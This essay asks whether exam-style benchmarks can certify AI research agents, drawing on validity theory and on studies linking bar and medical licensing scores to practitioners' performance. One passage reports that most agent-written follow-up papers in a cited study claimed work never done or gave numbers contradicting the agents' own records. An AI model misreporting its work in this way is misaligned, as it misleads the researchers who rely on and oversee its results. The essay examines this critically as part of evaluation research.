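# Whether exam-style credentials can certify research competence in AI agents

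## What an exam credential claims and how the claim is tested

A credential is a formal statement, usually based on a passed test, that its holder can do a particular kind of work. Governments require a licence to practise law or medicine, and many universities require students to pass a qualifying exam before they go on to a doctoral thesis. Margolis, Lipner and Buckendahl (2025), in *Assessment for Licensing and Certification*, cite estimates that more than 1,100 professions in the United States, accounting for about 30% of workers, require a licence.

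AI developers have borrowed the exam format, citing scores on benchmarks with fixed questions and known answers as evidence that a system can do some kind of work. That work has come to include science with the arrival of research agents, which are AI models that use tools to plan and run investigations and report the results. The question is whether a test score can certify such an agent's research competence the way a bar exam helps certify a lawyer.

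Two results from late 2026 show why the answer is not obvious. Xuan (2026), in *REE*, describes a "Research Entrance Exam" of 100 problems on which two agents, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol, beat established expert solutions 86% and 81% of the time. Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Into the Unknown*, had nine agents, including Claude Opus 5.5, write follow-up papers on open questions that scientists had proposed from their own work. None of the 135 papers met all the conditions the scientists set. The results can both be right, because an agent taking the entrance exam starts from a working solution and improves a number, whereas an agent writing a follow-up paper often has to decide what experiment would answer the question. It is still unclear how far either score supports a claim about research competence, and psychologists have argued over that kind of inference since the 1920s.

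### What a licence certifies

A licence certifies minimum competence. It is meant to protect the public from people who lack what the job requires. Kane (2009), looking back on eight years as research director of the National Conference of Bar Examiners in the United States, writes that a licence neither guarantees excellent work nor predicts how well someone will practise. Kane calls the tested competence "necessary but not sufficient". A lawyer who does not know contract law puts clients at risk, but knowing it does not make a lawyer effective.

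Licensing boards decide who passes by setting a cut score, the lowest passing score. Kane argues that it should be high enough to protect the public but no higher than entry-level practice requires, and warns that mastery beyond that level may not improve performance. A cut score separates those who pass from those who fail but gives little information about how people rank within each group, so the test publishers' association, in *testing in certification licensure settings*, advises against using a credentialing exam to choose between job applicants.

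Most AI benchmarks rank systems, usually without tying any score to the demands of a job. The Research Entrance Exam comes closer to a cut score because it includes a comparison with an expert solution. But that standard depends on how good the existing solution is, rather than on what a working scientist must be able to do.

The exam is also only one of several requirements. Margolis and colleagues name education and supervised experience as the usual others, and Kane adds a character review, which looks for problems such as felonies, lies about significant matters and substance abuse. Practitioners remain accountable after admission. NBCE (2005), the American examining board for chiropractors, lists disciplining practitioners among the ways states protect the public, and injured clients can sue for malpractice.

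Because of these other requirements, the exam can leave some skills untested. A bar exam does not need to include a case that takes months, because law schools assess many of the skills that only extended work reveals. A research agent's benchmark score is usually not backed by similar requirements. The agent has completed no supervised residency and has no licence to lose, so a reader who treats its score like a medical board result is assuming checks that nobody has made.

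Professions have also disagreed about who should examine candidates. Margolis and colleagues describe a common view among faculty that graduating from an accredited programme should be enough. They also describe the reply that schools have a reason to keep weak students, because they want the tuition revenue. An AI developer that publishes its own model's scores has the same kind of conflict of interest.

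### Six parts of research competence

A licence covers a stated kind of work, so a credential for research needs an account of what research requires. Six abilities matter here, and an example helps distinguish them. Suppose a laboratory asks an agent whether a new battery electrolyte wears out faster in the cold.

Knowledge is what the agent starts with, such as the chemistry of degradation, the earlier studies and the standard test cycle. Execution means carrying out the work, so that the code runs, the controls are in place and the measurements get made. Use of evidence is separate, since an agent could know the textbook answer, run the test properly and then report the textbook answer whatever the measurements showed. An agent that uses evidence reaches a different conclusion when the data reverse. Research judgement means telling which questions, plans and results are worth pursuing.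 In the laboratory, it might mean noticing that fast charging is degrading the cells and that temperature was the wrong thing to ask about. Honesty means that the report matches what happened, regardless of the agent's intent. If the report describes five repeats, five took place. Reliability means doing all of this as well on the tenth project as on the first.

Human licensing makes a similar division. Kane describes bar exams as measures of knowledge, skills and judgement, and notes that a high scorer may still lack other qualities, such as interpersonal skills, conscientiousness and honesty. The follow-up papers that Lee and colleagues collected suggest that agents, too, can have some of these qualities without others. Of the 135 papers, 114 failed an integrity check, most often because they reported work that the agent had never done or numbers that contradicted its own records. These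 agents could produce what looked like a finished study, and a test of execution might well reward that.

Judgement can be tested separately. *SciΠvot* (2026) presents the record of a research project and two plans, one of which reflects a senior researcher's correction. Thirteen PhD students and postdocs who were new to the projects identified the senior researcher's choice in 182 of 248 cases (73.4%), where guessing would give 50%. Either the record omits some of what the senior researcher knew, or competent people disagree about such choices. In both cases, it would not make sense to set the passing score for agents near 100%.

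Kane recommends adding the components of a bar exam into one total, so that strength in one makes up for weakness in another, because a rule that requires passing each component separately is only as consistent as its least reliable component. If each of six components correctly passes a fit candidate 95% of the time, and the errors are independent, only 74% of fit candidates pass all six. Yet licensing as a whole does set separate requirements, so a high exam score does not cancel a record of fraud. Honesty in a research agent seems to call for the same treatment, since an average would let good chemistry make up for invented data. The honesty test must then be reliable by itself.

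### From a score to a decision

Kane also developed a widely used account of how to check what a test score means. In a 2013 paper, Kane treats the proposed reading of a score as a network of inferences and assumptions that leads from what the test taker did to a conclusion and then to a decision. Validity is the degree to which evidence supports a particular reading or use of a score, so it is not a property of the test itself. The same bar exam score can be good evidence that a candidate knows contract law but poor evidence that the candidate will keep clients informed.

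The chain has four links: scoring, generalisation, extrapolation and decision.

Scoring turns a performance into a number. The evidence for this step is routine, and *Validation of educational assessments* gives carefully tested wording and rater training as examples. Scoring fails when the number does not reflect the performance, and no later analysis can correct such a score. *Measurement Without Validity* (Caban, 2026) reports that on one benchmark, agents that did nothing passed 38% of a set of airline booking tasks.

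Generalisation extends a result from the questions on the test to all the similar questions it might have contained. How well this works depends on the number of questions and how well they sample the field. Psychometricians measure this as reliability, which is 1 when two versions of a test agree perfectly about the candidates and 0 when they do not agree at all. Kane gives a reliability of about 0.9 for the 200 multiple-choice questions of the American bar exam and about 0.7 for its handful of essays and practical tasks. The typical error in one person's score equals the standard deviation of all scores times $\sqrt{1-\text{reliability}}$, so it is about a third of a standard deviation when reliability is 0.9 and more than half when it is 0.7.

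Agents need the same reliability check. On *Unsatz* (2026), an 80-problem benchmark of scientific discovery, GPT-6 Astra solved 48 problems and Claude Fable 5.1 solved 38. The standard error of each percentage was 3.7 points, so the totals are fairly reliable, but results on single problems were less so. When the same agent tried a problem again, the outcome matched the first attempt 78% of the time for these two leaders and 88% of the time for DeepSeek and Gemini. DeepSeek and Gemini look more consistent partly because they fail about four problems in five, and an agent that nearly always fails will usually repeat its result. A user who gives an agent one project cares about that project's outcome, so a reliable average is not enough.

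Extrapolation is the inference from performance on the test to performance on the job. Margolis and colleagues consider this inference, and the use that follows from it, much harder to support than scoring or generalisation. A medical exam tests knowledge and clinical judgement, but patient care also depends on whether the patient follows advice and how well the team communicates. A doctor who picks the right answer in an exam may also act differently on the ward.

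One remedy is to watch candidates at work, but Kane objects that the cases are then few and the observers differ. In J. P. Hubbard's bedside study of medical students, two observers who each saw the same student with a different patient agreed no more often than chance. Making a test more like the job therefore tends to strengthen extrapolation and weaken generalisation. The same trade-off applies to testing research agents. A benchmark can have hundreds of short questions that only faintly resemble research, or a dozen real projects from which it is risky to generalise.

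Decision is the step from the score to an action, such as granting a licence, and it depends on how much harm mistakes would do. A false pass exposes the public to an unfit practitioner, and a false fail keeps out a fit one. Boards know that some candidates near the cut score are misclassified, but not which ones. Retakes make false passes more likely. An unfit candidate with a 20% chance of passing on each attempt has a 49% chance of passing at least once in three independent attempts, and 89% in ten. A human candidate spends months studying for each retake, while a developer can run an agent ten times in an afternoon. It therefore matters more for agents than for people whether a reported score is the best, the latest or the average of several runs.

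Caban, who studies a related chain of task design, simulated users and automated judging, proposes combining the weaknesses at different links by multiplying the shares of valid signal that remain after each stage. Losses of 30%, 20% and 25% would leave 42% of the valid signal (0.70 × 0.80 × 0.75 = 0.42). Caban offers the formula as a heuristic and could not put a figure on the judging stage for any of the benchmarks examined, so the 42% is only an illustration. Kane takes a simpler and probably safer position, that one doubtful inference makes the conclusion doubtful, however good the others are. *A contemporary approach to validity arguments* accordingly recommends gathering evidence on the most questionable assumption first.

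Dai, a researcher at University College London, argues that the scheme does not specify clearly enough which claims belong under each of its four inferences, and that researchers in medical education have applied them inconsistently as a result. The criticism is fair, and the solution is to write out the claim for each inference before collecting evidence for it. Kane's advice that a modest claim needs less evidence also helps. For example, "answers graduate-level chemistry questions correctly" is far easier to defend than "can do chemistry research".

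### Content, criterion and construct

Papers on AI evaluation still commonly use an older vocabulary that sorts the evidence into content, criterion-related and construct validity. Goodwin (2002) credits Cronbach and Meehl with making this division in 1955.

Content validity concerns whether the test covers the work. *Licensure Examinations*, from the regulators' association CLEAR, explains that a licensing exam's content validity rests on a job analysis, a systematic study of what practitioners do. Coverage can also be too broad. Margolis and colleagues describe a case in which Utah ordered a woman to stop braiding hair without a cosmetology licence, and a court found that the licensing board had no reason to protect the public from braiding.

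Criterion validity is the degree to which scores correlate with an outside measure of real performance, called the criterion, such as patient deaths or published research. The evidence is concurrent if researchers measure both at about the same time and predictive if they measure the criterion later.

Construct validity concerns whether a test measures the ability it is named for. A test of scientific reasoning should agree with other tests of reasoning and should not mainly test memory for published papers. Other kinds of validity can mislead without this one. *Tracing the evolution of validity in educational measurement* quotes the psychologist J. P. Guilford, who held in 1946 that a test is "valid for anything with which it correlates". By that definition, the bar exam would be a valid test of family income if scores rose with income.

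Testing specialists disagree over whether a licensing exam needs criterion evidence. Kane thinks it should rest mainly on content, because success in a profession is hard to define and even harder to measure fairly, and because candidates who fail never practise and so can't be compared with those who passed. The National Academies' *Testing Teacher Candidates* (2001) records a stronger version of this view from the measurement specialist Richard Jaeger, who called criterion evidence "incongruent" with what a teacher licensing test is meant to show. Margolis and colleagues lean the other way. They argue that anyone who makes claims that reach beyond the test setting should carry out a programme of research on whether those claims hold, and that higher stakes require a stronger programme.

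Much of the disagreement is about what a credential claims. If a licence certifies only that its holder has learned certain essential things, an expert panel and a good job analysis can support that claim. But the public accepts the burdens of licensing because it expects safer lawyers and doctors, and that is a prediction about practice, which a panel cannot confirm by reading the questions. The claim that an agent can do research is also a prediction of this kind. Kane's further reservation about correlational studies is that the criterion needs its own validity argument. This is a reason to examine the criterion closely, but it does not seem sufficient reason to do without one.

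### Reading a correlation

Criterion evidence is usually a correlation, and the figures look small to newcomers. The correlation $r$ between two measures is their covariance divided by the product of their standard deviations. It runs from −1 to 1, with 0 meaning no linear relation. If $r$ is the correlation between exam scores and later performance, a candidate who scores one standard deviation higher than another has an expected performance $r$ standard deviations higher. The square of the correlation is the variance explained, which is the share of the variance in performance associated with differences in score. At $r = 0.35$, that share is about 12%. The other 88% is associated with everything else, including effort, colleagues, luck and errors in measuring performance.

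A correlation also translates into odds. Put both measures in standard units, assume that they are jointly normal, and write performance as

$$Y = rX + \sqrt{1-r^2}\,Z,$$

where $X$ is the exam score and $Z$ is everything unrelated to it. On a graph with $X$ and $Z$ as axes, the cloud of candidates is equally dense in every direction from the centre, so the share of candidates inside any wedge is the wedge's angle divided by the full circle, $2\pi$. Those who are above the median on both score and performance fill a wedge of angle $\pi/2 + \arcsin(r)$. Half of all candidates have above-median scores, so the chance that one of them is also an above-median performer is twice the wedge's share:

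$$P = \frac{1}{2} + \frac{\arcsin(r)}{\pi}.$$

With $r = 0.35$, this gives a probability of about 61% that an above-median scorer is also an above-median performer, and with $r = 0.7$ about 75%, compared with 50% by chance. At 61%, the score helps a client choosing one lawyer only a little, but a state that licenses thousands gets about 114 more above-median performers from every 1,000 above-median scorers than it would by chance.

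Observed correlations often understate the relation, for two reasons that have standard corrections. One is an unreliable criterion. Suppose that supervisors' ratings stand in for performance and have a reliability of 0.5, so that two independent ratings of the same people would correlate at only 0.5. Random noise in the ratings weakens any correlation with them, an effect known as attenuation. If $r_{YY}$ is the reliability of the criterion, the estimated correlation with noise-free performance is

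$$r_{\text{corrected}} = \frac{r_{\text{observed}}}{\sqrt{r_{YY}}}.$$

An observed correlation of 0.35 becomes $0.35/\sqrt{0.5}$, or about 0.49, and the chance in the example above rises from 61% to 66%. Researchers can test this correction by averaging four such ratings, which should raise the reliability from 0.5 to 0.8 and the observed correlation to about 0.44.

The formula is easy to abuse. A researcher who assumes a reliability of 0.25 without measuring it turns the same 0.35 into 0.70. The correction also doesn't help when the criterion measures the wrong thing. Kane points out that disciplinary records and income, the data most readily available on lawyers, depend more on character and personal traits than on the competence a bar exam tests.

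The other reason is range restriction, the weakening of an observed correlation when researchers can study only the people who passed. Among professional basketball players height may say little about skill, because nearly everyone is tall. If $u$ is the standard deviation of scores among all candidates divided by the standard deviation among those who passed, the estimate for all candidates is

$$R = \frac{r\,u}{\sqrt{1 + r^2\,(u^2 - 1)}}.$$

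If scores are normally distributed and 80% of candidates pass, $u$ is about 1.31 and an observed correlation of 0.35 becomes 0.44 after correction. If only half pass, $u$ is about 1.66 and the corrected correlation is 0.53. With the 80% pass rate, correcting first for the noisy ratings and then for the range restriction raises the correlation from 0.35 to 0.60 and the variance explained from 12% to 36%.

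The weakness of this correction is that it assumes boards select on the exam score alone, and that score and performance have the same linear relationship, with the same scatter, among those who failed as among those who passed. Nobody has observed how those who failed would perform, so the formula extrapolates from those who passed.

### Weak prediction among those who passed

An exam can therefore predict performance poorly among licence holders and still keep out many unfit candidates. Suppose exam scores correlate at 0.5 with true performance across all candidates, the lowest-scoring fifth fail, and the performance of those who pass is rated with a reliability of 0.5. Among those who pass, scores and ratings will correlate at about 0.29, so scores explain about 8% of the variance in ratings. Yet about 44% of those who failed would have been among the worst-performing fifth of all candidates,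 compared with 14% of those who passed.

The gap can widen further if the relation between knowledge and performance is not linear. Performance may rise steeply with knowledge up to some level and then stay flat, which is roughly what the idea of minimum competence assumes. If a board sets its cut score at the level where performance flattens, the correlation among those who passed is zero, and correcting for range restriction leaves it at zero. The exam would then look worthless in data from practising professionals, even though it did all that a licence requires.

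A worthless exam produces the same statistics as a valid one. To tell them apart, someone has to observe people who failed, or never took the exam, doing the job. Margolis and colleagues describe the gold standard as a comparison of those who pass with those who do not, and note that mandatory licensing makes this comparison impossible. It is feasible with voluntary certificates, such as those of the American medical specialty boards, because doctors without one may still practise. For research agents, the obstacle is mostly a matter of choice, because no law stops a laboratory from giving the same supervised projects to agents that passed a benchmark and agents that failed it, and comparing the work.

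## Bar exam scores and the performance of lawyers

The American bar exam partly avoids this obstacle because candidates who fail may try again. Some practising lawyers therefore have a failing first score on record, and the people who work with them can say how well these lawyers perform.

### What the exam asks candidates to do

The standard version of the bar exam is the Uniform Bar Examination, a 12-hour test from the National Conference of Bar Examiners (NCBE). Its 200 multiple-choice questions count for half the score, six half-hour essays for 30%, and two 90-minute performance tasks for 20%. A successor began to replace this exam in July 2026.

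McKinley and Donahue (2023), in NCBE's magazine, give an example of a multiple-choice question. A construction worker sues an insulation manufacturer, the manufacturer asks the court to rule in its favour because the worker has no evidence, and the candidate picks the worker's best response from four options. The multiple-choice questions and the essays both rely on rules the candidate has memorised.

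In a performance task, the candidate receives a packet of statutes, court opinions and a client's file, whose documents sometimes contradict one another, and drafts a legal analysis from it. The performance test is therefore a short work sample, a test in which the candidate does part of the job itself. McKinley and Donahue place it at "shows how" on a four-level scale from medical education, one level above the other parts of the exam, which are at "knows how". No part of the exam reaches the top level, "does", which refers to what practitioners do in their ordinary work.

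### Ratings of new lawyers in Nevada

Scott, Goggin and colleagues (2024), in *Putting the Bar to the Test*, compared bar exam scores with ratings of how well new lawyers do their jobs. In September 2021 they began emailing invitations to the 1,414 people who had taken Nevada's exam between 2014 and early 2020 and joined the state's bar, and 524 (37%) gave usable responses.

The researchers asked each lawyer to name two supervisors, two peers and one judge, who then rated the lawyer on 26 factors. Professors Marjorie Shultz and Sheldon Zedeck had drawn these factors from interviews and focus groups at Berkeley's law school. Each factor has a scale from 1 to 5, with examples of the behaviour that earns each rating. The lawyers also rated themselves on five of the factors. Nevada's bar exam used the national multiple-choice and performance tests, but the state set its own seven essays, one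 of them on legal ethics.

For each score, the table shows the largest share of variation in any group's ratings that the score explained by itself. It also shows the change in rating associated with a one-standard-deviation increase in score, after adjusting for age, gender, race, time since the exam and survey wave. Scott and colleagues express that change as a percentage of the five-point maximum, so 4% means 0.2 points.

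| First-attempt score | Variation explained, at most | Self | Peers | Supervisors | Judges |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole exam | 12% | 1% | 0% | 2% | 4% |
| Multiple choice | 10% | 2% | 0% | 2% | 3% |
| Performance test | 3% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 3% |
| Essays | 2% | 1% | 0% | 0% | 3% |
| Ethics essay alone | 7% | 0% | −1% | 1% | 2% |

Passing on the first attempt explained no more than 12% of the variation either. Supervisors rated first-time passers 5% higher and judges rated them 6% higher, though only the difference in supervisors' ratings was statistically significant.

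Scott and colleagues conclude that the exam does not meaningfully predict effectiveness. Their choice of units makes the effects look somewhat smaller than they are. Nearly all ratings fell between 3 and 5, so 0.2 points is a tenth of the range raters used. But even the strongest result in the study, which explains 12% of the variation, corresponds to a correlation of only 0.35, or about a 61% chance that an above-median scorer is also an above-median performer.

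### Could the study have missed a stronger relation?

Scores in this study are less restricted in range than in most studies of licence holders, because the researchers used scores from each lawyer's first attempt, which 84 of the 524 lawyers had failed. About half of those 84 received average or better ratings. If scores and ratings were normally distributed and correlated at 0.35, only about 29% would have received such ratings. Scott and colleagues infer that people who fail are no less effective than people who pass.

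That claim is stronger than the results support. Supervisors rated first-time passers a quarter of a point higher than lawyers who needed more than one attempt, a difference equal to an eighth of the range they used. Ratings also cluster near the top of the scale, so more than half of the lawyers may have been above the mean. More importantly, all 84 eventually passed, so the study has no ratings of the people the exam keeps out.

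Non-response could also hide a relation between exam scores and performance. Nearly two-thirds of the invited lawyers did not take part, and each rating required a reply from a busy supervisor or judge. If struggling lawyers were the most likely to ignore the invitation, the sample has too few of the poor performers a licensing exam is meant to screen out.

The lawyers also chose their own raters, and no peer gave a rating below 2.5. Friendly raters would explain why peers' ratings were unrelated to scores while judges' ratings were the most strongly related. But judges mostly see lawyers' written and oral arguments, which may be closer to what the exam tests.

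It is unclear what the ratings measure. Within each group of raters, the 26 factors reduced to a single dimension, which Scott and colleagues interpret as lawyering effectiveness. Raters would produce the same pattern if they gave colleagues they liked high marks on everything. Supervisors, peers and judges agreed only modestly about the same lawyer. If the scores of two equally well-informed raters would correlate at 0.5, correcting for that noise raises the 12% to 24%, but the peers' zero stays at zero. High scorers may also get jobs at more demanding firms, where supervisors judge them by a stricter standard.

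Most of these flaws would make a real relation look weaker rather than create a false one, so the true relation is probably stronger than it appears in the table. It would have to be much stronger for a score to predict one person's performance well. Even at a correlation of 0.6, about 30% of above-median scorers would perform below the median.

### Why the performance test did no better

The performance test explained at most 3% of the variation in lawyers' performance, and none of its effects was statistically significant, so resembling the job was not enough to make it the best predictor. Scott and colleagues suggest that tasks from a national body, or the way they are graded, may not match practice in Nevada.

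The performance test's two tasks are also a very small sample of anyone's work. Kane's reliability of 0.7 is for all eight written tasks together. If they contribute equally, the reliability of two tasks is only about 0.37, against 0.9 for the multiple-choice questions. The multiple-choice score explained 10% of the variation. A test with a reliability of 0.37 would explain about 4%, even if the skill it measures mattered as much as the knowledge the multiple-choice questions measure. Noise may therefore account for most of the performance test's weak result. It is not enough to account for the essays' result, because by the same reasoning they should have explained roughly 7% of the variation and they explained 2%.

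A longer work sample would be more reliable. *Relationship of Bar Examinations to Performance Tests of Lawyering Skills* (Klein, 1983) reports a trial in which 485 bar applicants also took a two-day test of basic oral and written legal tasks. Klein concluded that the two measured "similar but not identical skills". This gives the bar exam some support, since its scores partly reflect skill at tasks that are closer to a lawyer's work. But the trial compared two tests, and neither involved serving real clients.

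### Discipline as a measure of bad lawyering

Defenders of the exam usually point to disciplinary records, which do not depend on the opinions of a lawyer's friends. For *The High Cost of Lowering the Bar*, Anderson and Muller (2019) collected the public records of 240,707 lawyers who joined the California bar between 1975 and 2016. About 2.7% had been disciplined or had resigned with charges pending.

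Anderson and Muller did not have the lawyers' bar scores, so they estimated them. They predicted a bar score for each law school from the typical admission test scores of its entering students, and assigned it to every graduate of the school. They then modelled the risk of discipline for 104,992 lawyers. At the passing score of the time, 1440 out of 2000, the estimated risk over a 35-year career was 8.8%. It was 16.8% at a score of 1350 and 19% at 1330, compared with 3.7% for a typical first-time passer.

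These figures compare law schools. If graduates of less selective schools more often work alone for individual clients, who are more likely to complain than corporations are, the model's estimate of the effect of low scores will include the extra complaints. Anderson and Muller say they do not infer a causal relationship. Even if their estimates are right, 81% of lawyers who scored 1330 would finish a 35-year career without public discipline.

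A check on the model is more persuasive than the model. California admits most July passers in December and most February passers in June, and more than half of the June group had failed the exam before. After 35 years, 4.7% of the December group had a disciplinary record, compared with 9.1% of the June group. Adjusting for the mix of first-time and repeat takers in each group gives disciplinary rates of about 3.8% for first-time passers and over 12% for repeaters. This comparison uses no estimated scores, but it does not adjust for differences in school or type of practice.

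In Tennessee, lawyers who passed the bar exam on the second attempt were twice as likely to face discipline as those who passed on the first. In Connecticut, failing the exam also predicted discipline, but not once researchers accounted for law school rank and grades. Anderson and Muller reply, fairly, that grades predict bar scores very well. That also suggests that the exam may add little to what a transcript already shows.

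Anderson and Muller also point to disciplined lawyers in California, who often have to retake the exam and passed on only 37 of 360 attempts between 2011 and 2018. This evidence is weaker than it looks, because long-serving lawyers may fail a retake simply from having forgotten law they no longer use. Scott and colleagues cite an experiment in which 16 lawyers with a "super lawyers" designation sat a simulated multiple-choice section with nothing at stake. None reached a passing score, and those who had practised longest got the fewest answers right.

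*Examining the California Cut Score* (Winick, Quintanilla and colleagues, 2020) reached the opposite conclusion about discipline. It compared the cut scores of up to 48 jurisdictions with complaints, charges and disciplinary actions per 1,000 lawyers from 2013 to 2018, and found no significant relation with any of the three. In a separate analysis, it used records of 85,727 California examinees to simulate who would have passed at other cut scores. Lowering the cut score from 1440 to 1350 would have raised the share who eventually passed from 75.8% to 86.0%, and narrowed the gap between white and Black examinees from 27.4 to 19.4 percentage points.

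The comparison of jurisdictions is too crude to rule out a link between individual scores and discipline. Winick and colleagues acknowledge that states differ in how they investigate lawyers and how much they spend on it. Discipline is also very rare in the first ten years of practice, so the records from 2013 to 2018 mostly concern lawyers who joined the bar long before. With 48 independent jurisdictions, a correlation would have to reach about 0.28 to be statistically significant. Still, the result shows that a state cannot expect a higher cut score to produce a visible drop in complaints.

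Both sides rely on attorney discipline, which is a poor measure of performance. About a quarter of 1% of American lawyers faced discipline in 2019, and an event that rare limits how strongly any exam score could correlate with it. If scores were normally distributed and the lowest-scoring quarter of 1% were exactly the lawyers disciplined that year, the correlation would still be only about 0.16. Using discipline as the measure also treats all lawyers who weren't disciplined as equally good.

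Most disciplinary sanctions have little to do with what the bar exam tests. Winick and colleagues cite the Connecticut researchers' finding that 20% of sanctions were for failing to communicate with clients and 18% for lack of diligence, while only about 4% concerned competence. If people who fail the exam are disciplined more often, part of the reason may be that the habits that help someone prepare for an exam also help them return clients' calls.

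Wisconsin's "diploma privilege" lets law graduates practise without taking the bar exam. A study by Kyle Rozema, summarised by Winick and colleagues, found that in the first decade of their careers, lawyers with this privilege received public sanctions at similar rates to those who had passed an exam. Small differences emerged after ten years and larger ones after twenty. This is some evidence that the exam, or the preparation for it, protects the public, though the benefit seems modest and takes a long time to appear.

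### The NextGen exam

The NextGen exam is the successor to the Uniform Bar Examination, and NCBE designed it to test more of what lawyers do. It covers eight areas of law and seven skills, including negotiation and advising clients. According to NCBE (2026), 50 jurisdictions plan to adopt it by July 2028, and the old exam ends in February of that year.

NCBE's *The NextGen Uniform Bar Examination* (2026) describes an exam that lasts nine hours instead of twelve. Its 120 multiple-choice questions count for 49% of the score, three performance tasks for 30%, and six sets of questions, each about one client's situation, for 21%. Candidates should need about an hour for each performance task, so they will still spend about three hours on such tasks, but the tasks count for more of the score.

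NCBE maintains that a passing score "represents readiness for entry-level practice". The evidence it offers mostly concerns the exam itself. A survey of newly licensed lawyers' work determined the content, and expert panels helped set the passing standard. Reliability was 0.90 in a 2024 trial and 0.87 in a January 2026 trial. The typical error in one person's score was about 11.5 points on a scale from 500 to 750. That error is larger than the 10-point range, 610 to 620, that NCBE recommends for the cut score.

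NCBE also matched scores on the new exam to scores on the old one, which helps states keep their standards steady. Foster and Gutowski argue in *Breaking the Cycle* that the old exam is a flawed baseline because it scored candidates relative to one another. And the more closely pass decisions on the two exams match, the more likely the new exam is to predict lawyers' performance as weakly as the old one did in Nevada.

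None of this tests whether people who pass go on to practise well. That would be a lot to ask of an exam in its first year, but the planned monitoring does not include it either. The programme described in The Bar Examiner (2026), NCBE's magazine, covers score distributions, agreement among graders, signs of bias in questions and the performance of the software, but not lawyers' later work. Outside researchers may also find it harder to repeat the Nevada analysis, because candidates now receive a single score and, as The Bar Examiner confirms, NCBE does not report separate results for each type of question. Without those results, researchers could not tell whether the performance tasks predict how well lawyers practise any better than before.

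Washington State may soon be able to compare new lawyers from the same year who took the bar exam with those who did not. In July 2026, hardware and configuration problems forced the state to cancel its first sitting of the NextGen bar exam. Hill (2026), in *NCBE kicks in $50K to Washington bar examinee reimbursement fund*, reports that 171 candidates took a makeup exam in September and that others were offered admission without one. Supervisors could rate both groups within a few years. However, the candidates chose their own route, so the groups may differ in other ways, and there are too few of them for disciplinary records to reveal much.

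## Medical exam scores and the outcomes of patients

Hospitals record whether each patient lives or dies, so researchers can judge doctors' performance without relying on complaints or colleagues' opinions. Several large studies have matched those records to doctors' exam scores, and these studies are probably the best evidence that an exam can predict job performance.

To get a licence, American doctors must pass all three steps of the United States Medical Licensing Examination (USMLE). Many then seek a voluntary certificate in a specialty. In internal medicine, the American Board of Internal Medicine (ABIM) sets the certification exam, which doctors take soon after residency, the years of supervised work that follow medical school.

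### Licensing scores and hospital deaths

Norcini, Grabovsky and colleagues (2024, *Academic Medicine*) linked doctors' USMLE scores to 196,881 hospitalisations in Pennsylvania between 2017 and 2019 of patients with heart attacks, heart failure, pneumonia, strokes or chronic lung disease. The study covered more than 1,750 doctors, all family physicians or general internists, according to USMLE's *New Study* (2023). Each standard deviation increase in a doctor's average score was associated with 5.51% lower odds of a patient dying in hospital. Patients of higher-scoring doctors also went home sooner, though The Sheriff of Sodium's *Journal Club*, a critique on a medical blog, puts the difference at less than two hours.

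Abulela, Jurich and colleagues (2025), in *Are Physicians' USMLE Scores Associated With Patient Mortality?*, reanalysed the same data with a model that separates differences between doctors from differences between hospitals. They kept one hospitalisation per patient, which left 150,907 patients and 1,744 doctors. A score one standard deviation higher was associated with 6% lower odds of death (95% confidence interval 1% to 11%). About 27 of every 1,000 patients in this sample died, so this amounts to one or two fewer deaths per 1,000.

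Their results also allow an estimate of how much of the difference between doctors goes with the score. On the scale the model uses, the logarithm of the odds, the remaining variance between doctors is 0.20. An odds ratio of 0.94 per standard deviation adds $(\ln 0.94)^2$, or about 0.004, so the score's share is

$$\frac{(\ln 0.94)^2}{(\ln 0.94)^2 + 0.20} \approx 0.02.$$

Exam scores account for 2% of the variance between doctors in patient survival, a correlation of about 0.14. A doctor with an above-median score would have a 54% chance of better-than-median patient survival. The strongest result in the Nevada study of lawyers was larger, at 12% of the variance. The 2% probably understates how well the exam measures skill, because some of the variance between doctors must come from differences in their patients' health that the model could not adjust for. The data also exclude doctors who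 never passed.

### Certification scores and new hospital doctors

In *Associations of Internal Medicine Residency Milestone Ratings and Certification Examination Scores*, Gray, Vandergrift and colleagues (2024) followed 6,898 newly trained hospitalists (doctors who specialise in caring for hospital patients) across 455,120 hospitalisations under Medicare, the public insurance programme for older Americans. Patients whose doctor scored in the top quarter on the American Board of Internal Medicine (ABIM) exam were 8.0% less likely to die within seven days than those whose doctor scored in the bottom quarter (95% confidence interval 3.1% to 13.0%). They were also 9.3% less likely to return to hospital within seven days of discharge.

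About 35 of every 1,000 patients died within seven days. An 8% reduction would mean about three fewer deaths for every 1,000 patients moved from bottom-quarter to top-quarter doctors, if the scores reflect a real difference in care. The confidence interval runs from one to nearly five fewer deaths. The same calculation gives about five fewer readmissions.

Nobody could see a difference this small in one doctor's record. The average doctor in the study had 66 of these hospitalisations and would expect two or three deaths among them, and the gap between the top and bottom quarters is less than a fifth of a death. But across the whole sample, assuming the bottom quarter of doctors treated a quarter of the patients, about 320 more of those patients would have survived the first week if they had died at the top quarter's rate.

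By 30 days the relative difference in deaths had shrunk to 3.5%, but because 88 of every 1,000 patients had died by then, this was still a difference of about three deaths per 1,000. The extra survivors of the first week seem to have mostly stayed alive, although the 30-day estimate is too imprecise to be sure. The difference in readmissions had disappeared by 30 days, perhaps because later returns to hospital depend more on a patient's home and other doctors.

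A newer study found the same pattern with the online test that ABIM uses to check certified doctors' knowledge over the years. Among more than 4,000 hospitalists, with over 260,000 hospitalisations, higher scorers' patients were less likely to die or be readmitted within seven days (ABIM, 2025). However, these patients were seen in the two years before the test, so the study is evidence that knowledge and good outcomes go together, but not that a score predicts future work. Doctors at good hospitals may simply learn more there.

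Studies beyond this group of American hospital doctors found similar results. *Fitness to practise sanctions in UK doctors are predicted by poor performance* reports that doctors who did poorly on two British postgraduate exams were more likely to be sanctioned. It also describes a 2014 study by Norcini and colleagues in which foreign-trained doctors with lower USMLE scores had higher patient mortality a decade later.

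*Does higher performance in a national licensing examination predict better quality* (Asemu, Yigzaw and colleagues, 2024) studied 56 anaesthetists in Ethiopia. Those with higher licensing scores had fewer patients with critical incidents, such as dangerously low blood pressure, but they did not follow safety standards more closely or have more satisfied patients. The size of the reported effect on critical incidents is hard to believe, because an 18% fall in the odds for each percentage point of score would mean a fall of about 80% for each standard deviation.

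### Why supervisors' ratings did not predict deaths

Gray's team also had the ratings, known as milestones, that residency programmes give their trainees in six areas, including medical knowledge, patient care and professionalism. Patients of doctors with high overall ratings died 2.7% more often than patients of doctors with low ones, a difference well within chance (the interval runs from 5.2% fewer deaths to 10.6% more). Even the rating for medical knowledge had no relation to any outcome, although people who have worked beside a doctor for years might be expected to know more than a one-off exam can reveal.

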